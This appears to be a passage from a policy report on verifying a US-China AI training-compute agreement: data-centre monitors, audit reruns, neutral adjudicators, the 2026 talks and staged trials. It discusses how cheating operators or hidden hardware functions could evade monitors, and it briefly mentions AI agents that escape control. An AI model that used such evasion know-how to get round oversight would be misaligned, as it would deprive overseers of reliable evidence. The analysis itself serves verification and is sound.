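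This reply covers only data that leaves through the agreed cable. A Chinese monitor would still have access to American traffic and could store some of it for a technician to collect, or try to send it by radio. The host would need to shield the device, filter its power supply and supervise every visit. When a monitor wore out, technicians from both countries should destroy it inside the building, because neither the American operator nor the Chinese inspectors could let the other take it away. China could also supply identical spares, from which the Americans could pick some at random to take apart before any had handled real data.

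The Chinese computers in an American audit room would be more dangerous than the taps, because they would process readable requests and model weights. Even if their output were checked, they could still leak a little information through deliberate failures. American officials would have to decide whether a few leaked bits were tolerable, just as they would be asking Beijing to decide about American computers in China. If Washington considered that risk unacceptable at its own most sensitive sites, it could not reasonably expect Beijing to accept it at equivalent ones, and both governments would have to rely on power readings and chip counts there instead.

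## What third countries could inspect or decide

Both governments might accept audits more readily if a third country or an international body did part of the work, such as inspecting sites, making or certifying monitoring devices, hosting a neutral computing facility for audits, or judging disputed alarms. These jobs require very different kinds of access, and a country that suits one may be unacceptable for another.

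### Four jobs and the fears they answer

Site inspections need the least new technology, and Scher and Thiergart propose using international inspectors. If the inspectors came from a third country, Beijing would worry less about American officers mapping buildings that its armed forces also use. It could still fear that the inspectors' notes would reach Washington. Inspectors also can't detect a backdoor by looking at a rack. Scher and colleagues propose that a technical body coordinate verification alongside the two governments' own checks, since neither government is likely to rely solely on others' findings for its security.

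A third country's laboratories could certify a monitor, or its factories could make one. This would address the fear that an American monitor copies more than it should. But a certificate only means that the laboratory found nothing, and Crypto AG's customers thought they were buying from a neutral country. Using a third country's device alongside the other two would be safer than relying on it alone. Harack and colleagues suggest that systems from the prover, the verifier and a third party could compute the same commitments and alert everyone if one differed. Beijing would then only have to believe that the third device was independent of the American one.

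The most ambitious role for a third country would be hosting the jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. They suggest putting it in a state not strongly aligned with either side, and nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both governments. American computers would no longer have to sit inside a Chinese data centre, but Chinese requests and model weights would have to travel abroad, which Cankaya's design avoids.

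The host could also seize the building. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest each government might keep the right to wipe or destroy every data storage device inside. A cheating state could use this right to interrupt an audit, but the verifier would still hold the hashes and could demand the same data again. Spreading the work over several host countries would stop any one of them from winning concessions by threatening to close its facility. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, though they concede some security problems have no publicly known solution.

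Of the four jobs, judging alarms requires the least access to secrets. It also addresses the fear that Washington will treat an ambiguous alarm as proof and use it to justify sanctions, a fear no chip design can remove. In Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China are the first members of the council that governs the agreement, so a dispute between them could easily end in a deadlock that an outside judge could break. But none of the four jobs would stop Nvidia from disabling a chip unless the third country also held a key to the chip's firmware.

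### How the nuclear inspectorate divides the work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. It chooses its own cameras, seals and detectors, but member states help develop many of them, and it sometimes shares instruments with a plant's operator. The agency therefore needs ways to check that a reading is genuine, whoever built the instrument. Its cameras digitally sign their images. Its traditional metal seals need no electronics, because technicians photograph the random scratches inside the cap before an inspector attaches the seal, and check that they match when the seal returns to Vienna. The agency also sends dust wiped from surfaces to laboratories in several countries, without telling them which site it came from.

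Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard inspection agreement, the agency proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also withdraw its acceptance later, as Iran did in September 2023 for about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's governing board can consider the matter, but it cannot force a state to admit anyone. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by having both governments approve a large pool of inspectors in advance and choosing teams from it at random.

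The agency promises to collect only the information it needs and to protect industrial secrets. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors study the design documents on the state's premises and leave them there. An audit room inside a Chinese data centre would follow the same principle.

IAEA inspectors gather technical evidence and report to the director general, who reports to a board of 35 governments. The board makes the political decision about whether a state has broken its obligations, and it can refer a state in non-compliance to the UN Security Council. In June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against.

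This system has never had to restrain the United States or China. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, both admit IAEA inspectors only to civil facilities they volunteer, and either could veto Security Council action against itself. From 1996 to 2002, the agency worked with the United States and Russia on an information barrier for surplus weapons material, but the three never put it into service.

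Physical evidence also makes nuclear inspection easier. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a wipe years later, while a computation may leave no trace unless someone records it. If a nuclear plant's accounts are ambiguous, the agency can measure the whole stock again, though Baker and colleagues note that this is slow and costly. Inspectors can't remeasure last month's computations and can only check the records of them. Timing is another difficulty. The agency aims to take no more than about a month to detect the diversion of material that could go straight into a bomb, but 100,000 accelerators could reach the training cap in that time.

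### Who could count as neutral

Beijing is likely to judge a country's neutrality by whether Washington could make that country act against China. The countries that know most about chips are not very neutral by that standard. Taiwan manufactures most of the leading accelerators, the Netherlands supplies the machines that print their finest patterns, Japan supplies other machines and materials, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory. Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a state party. The other three are American allies, and the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their controls on chipmaking machines in 2023 after pressure from Washington.

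These countries could still provide useful evidence. Their companies' shipping records would help inspectors check a chip count. Beijing could compare those records with its own customs data, but it would have no similar way to check a verdict from these countries.

Singapore is a more plausible host. It has good relations with both governments, and the AI safety research agenda it published in 2025 drew on American and Chinese researchers. But American warships use its naval base, and its economy depends heavily on trade with China, so either side could put pressure on it.

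Switzerland has a longer tradition of neutrality, but a parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG. American and Chinese officials still chose Geneva for their first formal talks on AI risks in May 2024. Beijing might be more willing to let Swiss judges settle disputes than to rely on Swiss encryption equipment.

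The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy to host a large facility, but they need American export licences for their best accelerators. G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Beijing would see that agreement as evidence of American leverage. Washington has long worried about the region's ties to China.

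A UN body would have broader support, but the UN has no inspectorate for AI. The General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists in 2025 to assess evidence on non-military AI, and the United States voted against appointing its members in 2026. An inspection body would need far more authority than this panel has.

China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it in July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among its members and describes it as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi presented it as an answer to the call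 of the Global South. The aims listed in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) are international cooperation, governance, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair"; they do not include inspection.

Washington is very unlikely to accept an organisation based in Shanghai as a neutral judge. Both governments might accept individual members such as Brazil or Indonesia, which could supply inspectors without involving the organisation.

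The two governments may not need a perfectly neutral country. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which has sat in The Hague since 1981, has nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six choose the other three from third countries. A smaller AI panel could work the same way. Beijing and Washington would each appoint one member, and those two would choose a chair. The agreement would need a fallback, such as drawing lots from an approved list, in case they could not agree.

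### A disputed alarm

Suppose an audit room in a Chinese data centre reruns 10,000 recorded requests in a month, and one rerun gives a different reply from the record. China blames a hardware error, while the United States suspects that an undeclared model produced the reply. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. Readily excusing technical faults makes cheating safer, but treating every fault as a violation will soon cause the agreement to collapse.

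Stray hardware errors are rarer than this excuse implies. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of device computation. If each of the 10,000 requests occupied eight accelerators for ten seconds, they would have taken about 222 chip-hours in total, and the chance of even one such error would be about 1 in 150,000. Modern accelerators may be less reliable. Meta counted six cases of silently corrupted data during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or roughly 280 per billion chip-hours. Even at that rate, the chance would be only about 1 in 16,000. A defective chip or an incomplete record would be a more believable innocent explanation.

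A neutral adjudicator could narrow down the cause without reading the request or the model. The table covers only cases where the recorded reply matches its original hash, because a mismatch would mean China had failed the audit outright.

| Possible cause | Result of the first reruns | What further checks would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stray hardware error | All three sets of computers agree with one another but not with the record | Other records from the same chip pass |
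| Incomplete record | Same | Corrected settings reproduce the recorded reply exactly |
| False declaration | Same | No permitted settings reproduce it, and related records also fail |
| Sabotaged audit computer | One set disagrees with the other two | The fault disappears when inspectors fit a spare |
| Sabotaged accelerator | Same as a hardware error | Errors cluster on one make of chip or at suspicious times |

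The adjudicator would need the original hash, proof of when each government received it, and the result from each set of computers. It would also need the serial number and repair history of the accelerator that produced the reply. If accused of keeping an incomplete record, China could clear itself quite convincingly, because the hash fixed the reply before the audit and a false explanation would have to reproduce that reply exactly.

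Sabotage is harder to settle. If two sets of computers agree and the third differs, the third is the obvious suspect, but Beijing could fear that Washington had recruited the neutral country. A two-to-one result should therefore determine only where investigators look first. A hidden function in an American accelerator could also frame China by corrupting a reply, and a single case might be indistinguishable from a fault.

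Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both sides. If that fails, it examines the suspect area more intensively. Suppose a joint trial has shown that honest faults cause one rerun in 100,000 to fail, and Washington suspects that one request in 10,000 broke the rules. In 50,000 further reruns, an honest operator would average 0.5 failures and a cheating one about 5.5. If the adjudicator closed the case when there was at most one new failure, it would clear the honest operator 91% of the time and the cheating one less than 3% of the time. A cheating operator could not improve its chances by ceasing to cheat, because the reruns draw on records that already exist. The trial has to take place before any alarm, because afterwards each government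 would argue for whichever fault rate helped its case.

If the numbers were inconclusive, people might have to read the records. Baker and colleagues would have the prover's own employees read them first. Harack and colleagues suggest assessors in a neutral facility who could report only one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. Because the assessors would remember what they read, they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or major AI company. Confining them to an isolated site for years would protect the secrets better, but Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases.

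In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that suspect computers be shut down during an investigation. Beijing would have good reason to resist this, because a series of false alarms could have the same effect as a kill switch. The agreement should let only the adjudicator order a shutdown, and any shutdown should cover only the suspect computers and end automatically after a few days.

Cankaya wants the procedure to end reliably in a finding of either technical error or malice. In some cases this won't be possible, so the governments should also agree in advance on what happens when the finding is "unexplained". Under a training cap, they could count the unexplained computing time as if it had gone into a forbidden run. A day without reliable records on 1,000 accelerators would add 24,000 chip-hours to the count, about 0.035% of the 69 million needed to reach the cap. With an annual allowance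 of 5% of the cap, each state could have more than 140 such findings a year without being accused of cheating. This would not work for a ban on uses, because a single short reply could violate the ban.

### One more possible spy

Every additional participant could steal secrets or pass them on. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling the UN commission in charge. Beijing could fear that a neutral team would be exploited in the same way, especially if it used American equipment.

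This risk is much smaller if the third country never has sole access. Cankaya would let the prover insist that inspection teams be made up of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Harack and colleagues consider encrypting data in a neutral facility so that reading it requires keys from both governments and possibly a neutral party. Suppose each of three keyholders independently had a 10% chance of being compromised. The chance of a leak would be about 27% if any one of them could read the data alone, but 0.1% if reading it required all three keys. Beijing's own key would give it most of this protection, and adding a neutral key would not create another way to read the data.

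The argument is weaker in the audit room, because the third country's computers would have to process readable Chinese data. Their outputs would go through the same checks as the American computers' outputs, but they would be another set of foreign machines that could leak a bit of information through a deliberate failure. Beijing could ask to keep them off until the American and Chinese computers produced different results, so that they would process only the disputed records.

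## What each government would have to concede

Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a rule before a monitor or a neutral judge could usefully check compliance. They resumed official talks on AI in 2026 after a gap of more than two years. By early December they had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious incidents, but their main statements did not cover how either would check the other's data centres.

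### What the 2026 talks put in writing

The Geneva dialogue of May 2024 did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 this was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

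Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, which is part of their trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it. They held the first session during trade consultations on 20–23 September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same two measures but called the technology artificial intelligence. The fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue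 amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced less in writing. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It lists "super intelligence" among the areas where Trump wanted more cooperation. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but the account does not link it to AI.

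Trump and Bessent made larger claims orally. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

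Neither Chinese account of the leaders' September and November talks mentions verification, nor do Stan and Berkowitz in describing the American fact sheet. Chip controls were a source of friction rather than an agreed topic. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced its licence rule for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump said that he and Xi had not spent much time on Nvidia, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

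When The Korea Times published *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) on 3 December, the US and Chinese leaders were due to meet again within days at the G20 summit in Miami. Their militaries had made slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. If that memorandum is this hard to finish, an agreement that lets inspectors into data centres will probably take years.

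### What officials and scholars have said

Trump's position shifted during the autumn. On the day of the September talks, he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed China felt the same, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later, he said the United States would not slow down. He also did not want to "integrate" with China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By late November, he wanted joint guardrails but still opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

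Trump may have been thinking of shared technology, but his reasoning also applies to inspections, since the country that is ahead has more secrets to lose. He puts the American lead at a year or more, and a stolen training method could shorten it. Negotiators would have to persuade him that a monitor would expose little if it reported only whether a country is complying.

Bessent has been more specific, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also mentioned protocols for AI agents that escape control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue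 'important pathway' for global governance*. None of this requires verification yet. Two governments can compare testing methods without trusting each other's account of what they have built, but they would need evidence once either promised to limit its own AI work.

Xi said in September that China and the United States should each use their strengths and not guard against each other (李 and 颜, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, 2026). Asked in November about an American deal with nine countries on AI supply chains, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups and called on all sides to promote both the development and the governance of AI (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). Another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, insisted in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though he was also willing to talk to Washington (UDN, *中美AI對話 陸外交部：應堅持發揮聯合國主渠道作用*).

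None of these Chinese statements proposes slowing AI down, and none accepts or rejects foreign inspection of data centres. But they point to a disagreement about who would run an agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. A third-country judge would therefore be easier to include in a bilateral treaty than in a UN body, and Beijing would be free to report the results to the UN.

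Academics in both countries, who don't speak for their governments, discuss distrust more openly. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Brookings (2026) quotes an American participant in a seven-year unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua, who says it rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. The clearest joint call for verification came from a group of scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who met in Venice in September 2024. They asked for funding to develop verification methods that protect secrets and might one day let states check each other's declarations of large training runs.

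Other Chinese scholars suspect that Washington wants an unequal bargain. Cui Fan, a trade specialist in Beijing, thinks Washington hopes to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The article also calls three-way nuclear negotiations unfair at this stage because China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia.

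Beijing could object to a freeze on each country's total AI computing power, because the United States has received roughly seven times as much as China since 2022 and a freeze would lock in that ratio. A cap on the size of any single training run would be fairer to Beijing, since the same limit would apply to both countries, and it would still prevent the largest runs.

### Four packages compared

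Negotiators could assemble the methods described so far into four packages.

**Package A** uses location and attestation features that vendors build under an American law like the Chip Security Act. Only the vendor signs the firmware. Beijing would have to accept that a system Washington designed to enforce export controls against China provides neutral evidence.

**Package B** keeps the features inside the chip but requires publishing the design of the part that signs reports, freezing that part's firmware, and getting both governments' signatures on any other update.

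**Package C** requires no changes to the accelerators. Each government makes its own monitors for the other's data centres and audits a sample of the recorded work. Reports from Nvidia's or Huawei's chips are only optional evidence.

**Package D** uses no special hardware. Inspectors count chips and check cables, and each government also uses shipping records, electricity data, satellite images and its own intelligence.

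The table shows how each package would look to a government that distrusts the other side's vendors. The second column covers only the shutdown risk each package would add, because China's existing Nvidia chips carry some shutdown risk under all four packages.

| Package | Added shutdown risk | Hidden functions | Disclosure | Reciprocity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High over time: one vendor can change the firmware | Could forge reports or leak data | Low: identity and location | Poor: chips inside the US are exempt | Exported American chips; shows where they are, not what they compute |
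| B | Low if no chip needs an update or permit to run | Less likely in firmware, still possible in silicon | Moderate: usage reports, plus part of the vendor's design | Possible if Chinese makers join | Mostly new chips |
| C | Low if the host builds the part that forwards traffic | Matter little in accelerators; foreign monitors could leak | High: foreign computers process sampled records | Good: the same equipment rules for both | All makes at declared sites; weak inside the newest racks |
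| D | None | Irrelevant to the evidence | Moderate: site layouts, chip numbers, staff interviews | Good, though the US has more sites to open | All makes, and the best chance of finding hidden sites; cannot identify a model |

Package A would be the quickest to introduce but is the least acceptable to Beijing. It is suited to export enforcement and gives Washington little help in verifying an AI treaty, because a chip in an approved building can still be used for a forbidden training run.

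Package B would give the most detailed evidence if it worked, but Beijing would have to buy redesigned American chips while trying to end its reliance on them. ChinaTalk attributes roughly 912,000 H100-equivalents in China to foreign makers, and replacing them at $30,000 each would cost about $27 billion. That would cover only half the computing power inside China unless Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers redesigned their chips as well. Package B makes more sense as a long-term project to develop one small device, such as a chip that compares fingerprints.

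Package D is the easiest to start, but it suits some rules better than others. An inspector can confirm that a hall contains 100,000 accelerators but cannot see whether they are running a model for users or training one. A hall that size could reach the training cap within a month. Inspectors could much more reliably check a physical rule, such as a limit on the size of a cluster or a ban on fast links between groups of 128 accelerators. Developers would dislike such a rule because it would also prevent many legal training runs.

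Package C can check what the accelerators do, so they could keep their fast links. But nobody has built the whole system, and both governments would have to let foreign computers process some readable data. Packages C and D complement each other because inspectors and intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites while monitors checked the declared ones. Neither package requires new American chips or compulsory firmware updates, so they would add very little to the probability of a shutdown (*Δp* in the case for refusal). A combination of C and D is the most promising offer to Beijing, with power meters replacing audit rooms at sites too sensitive for foreign computers.

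### Washington's side of the bargain

Washington would have to keep treaty information away from export enforcement, or Chinese companies would leave smuggled Nvidia chips out of their declarations. The agreement could bar prosecutors from using the declarations in cases about chips that entered China before a fixed date. That date should fall before the plan is announced, or smugglers would rush to bring in more chips before the cutoff.

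The Commerce Department's export-control office would resist giving up this evidence, as would many supporters of the Chip Security Act in Congress. Bessent and He negotiate both trade and AI, which adds to the difficulty. They could be tempted to exchange access to data centres for access to chips, and a later quarrel over tariffs could then end the inspections. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

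Washington would also have to give up the option of disabling chips in China remotely. It could promise never to do so or ask a company to do so, and both governments could agree that no treaty device may make an accelerator's operation depend on a permit or an update. Inspectors could test the devices, but they might miss a hidden function, so they could not confirm that Washington was keeping its promise. The promise would still deter Washington somewhat, because using such a function would openly break the agreement and free China from its limits.

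Congress would need to exempt chips at monitored sites from any feature that could disable them, which the Commerce Department might later require under the Chip Security Act. Officials who want enforcement built into chips would object that reports alone might come too late, but built-in enforcement is worth little if Beijing refuses to sign because of it.

Admitting Chinese monitors would probably be the hardest concession for Washington to win support for at home. Counter-intelligence officials and data-centre owners would resist it, and a 2018 law bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use Huawei equipment as a substantial or essential part of a system. Microsoft and Google both sell to the government, so either Congress would have to make an exception or Beijing would have to choose another manufacturer. The first monitors could go into buildings with no government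 customers. Washington would also have to include Google's TPUs in the count.

The audits could move to a neutral country because of concerns about data leaks, but Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. An American company would need an exception to build the audit facility there, or a public laboratory would have to build it.

Beijing may also ask Washington to guarantee a supply of chips. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none. His cabinet is split, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favouring sales and Bessent more hawkish, according to KJZZ. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, is therefore more likely than Lutnick to resist this concession. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who shared Lutnick's view, resigned as chief executive in November.

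A broad US promise to relax chip export controls would be hard to believe. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how Trump scrapped his predecessor's chip-export rule and relaxed some controls while Congress tried to tighten them. His successor could reverse whatever he promises. Beijing also may not want many more American chips, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200.

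Packages C and D do not depend on American chips, so a narrower promise would be enough. Washington could guarantee that, while the agreement lasts, chips already under monitoring will receive spare parts and security repairs. Nvidia would welcome that guarantee, and it would give China no additional computing power.

### Beijing's side of the bargain

Beijing would have to open data centres to American inspectors and, under package C, let American computers process samples of Chinese data. The armed forces and the Ministry of State Security would resist, especially where a building serves both civilian and military users. Employees would also need legal protection before they could speak freely to inspectors. China's 2023 revision of its counter-espionage law extended the definition of spying to cover documents and data that concern national security, and an engineer might reasonably fear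 that describing a server hall would count as spying.

Both governments will want to exempt some sites. How large an exemption is safe can be calculated from the training cap. At the speed assumed earlier, an accelerator performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year, so the number needed to reach the cap in a year is

*10²⁶ ÷ (1.3 × 10²²) ≈ 8,000*.

With more than about 8,000 such accelerators in unmonitored exempt sites, a country could break the cap within a year. That is less than half a percent of the computing power in China, by ChinaTalk's central estimate. If Beijing exempted a fifth of its computing power and could link those chips together, it could reach the cap in about eight days. A military exemption of any useful size would therefore need power meters and regular chip counts. American military sites would need the same monitoring, and the Pentagon would probably object as strongly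 as the Chinese armed forces.

Beijing would also have to declare how many accelerators Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic makers have produced, and give inspectors enough records of memory purchases and packaging to check the numbers. The declaration would show Washington where Chinese production was weakest, which could guide the next round of export controls. Chipmakers and the ministries that support them would have good reason to resist unless Washington agreed not to use the information this way, and Beijing would find such an agreement hard to verify. Beijing could reduce this risk by declaring totals first and opening individual factory records only when the totals did not fit other evidence.

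The Ministry of State Security might be an even more determined opponent, because an accurate register would expose the supply routes of the team that reportedly helps companies smuggle chips. Xi has the authority to overrule the ministry, but he would probably want something visible in return, such as the amnesty for chips already in the country.

Including Huawei would require giving American auditors either Ascend chips or their technical details, in addition to a production count, so that they could rerun Chinese computing work. Huawei would worry about showing its design to a country that has restricted its business since 2019. Washington would have to license its auditors to use Ascend chips and deal with Huawei, and members of Congress could attack both permissions as a reward for a sanctioned company. Both governments would have to defend Huawei's participation to their own hardliners.

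Beijing would also have to accept that the first inspections would rest on a bilateral agreement, because Washington refuses anything that resembles global governance. Beijing could still support the UN as the main channel for global rules. This concession should be easy to make, since Guo has already described talks with Washington as compatible with the UN's role.

### Steps that either side could reverse

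Neither government is likely to make these concessions all at once. A series of small trials would let each learn something before taking a risk that is hard to undo.

1. Define an incident and test the channel. Officials could rehearse a case where an AI agent attacks computers in both countries, and agree what each would report within a day. The drill could later include a broken treaty monitor.
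2. Exchange monitoring equipment. Each side would give the other several identical taps and glass splitters and let its engineers take some of them apart. The devices would not yet handle any real data.
3. Run a joint trial on two small clusters, one of Nvidia chips in the United States and one of Huawei Ascends in China.
4. Monitor one commercial data centre in each country for six months. Inspectors would begin with chip counts and power readings and add the audit room only in the second half.
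5. Apply a training cap to all large commercial sites for one year, with power meters and counts at the exempt ones.

The trial in step 3 could use 128 accelerators on each side to run open-weight models on public text, so a complete leak would reveal nothing of value. Even if the monitors failed entirely, either cluster would need about 60 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. American engineers would still need permission to work with Ascend chips, but neither country would have to expose a working data centre.

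Engineers could use the same trial to settle questions that diplomats would otherwise argue over during a crisis, starting with how often equipment fails when no one is cheating. By the rule for clean audits, about 300,000 reruns without a failure would show with 95% confidence that such failures affect fewer than one rerun in 100,000. If each rerun took ten seconds, one server with eight accelerators could finish in about five weeks.

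The teams should also take turns to cheat. Suppose the Chinese team secretly ran 20 forbidden jobs of different kinds and the American monitors caught every one. The lowest detection rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence would be

*0.05^(1/20) ≈ 86%*.

If the monitors missed several tricks, the engineers would know what to repair. The result would apply only to the tricks the Chinese team was willing to reveal, and each government would probably withhold its best ones. Outside specialists could add their own.

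Both governments may have to change who takes part in the talks before step 3. The 2024 Geneva meeting mismatched American technical experts with Chinese political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Trade negotiators now lead for both countries, and they can approve a trial but cannot judge whether a tap leaks information. China's internet regulator, which summoned Nvidia over the H20, took part in the earlier dialogue as a supporting agency, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The regulator would be an obvious choice to examine the American equipment. The American team could include national laboratories that have worked on nuclear information barriers.

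Every step should end on a fixed date unless both governments renew it, and both sets of monitors should be removed in the same week. A government could then leave after a trial without looking as if it were preparing to cheat. Leaving would become more serious in step 5, so the agreement for that step should set a notice period during which inspections continue.

The early steps would also help show why a government refused. A trial with public models and Ascend chips would involve no American accelerators and put no Chinese secrets at risk. If Beijing still refused, it would probably be objecting to verification itself or to the terms of the wider bargain. The same would be true of Washington if it refused to let Chinese engineers monitor 128 accelerators running a model that anyone can download.
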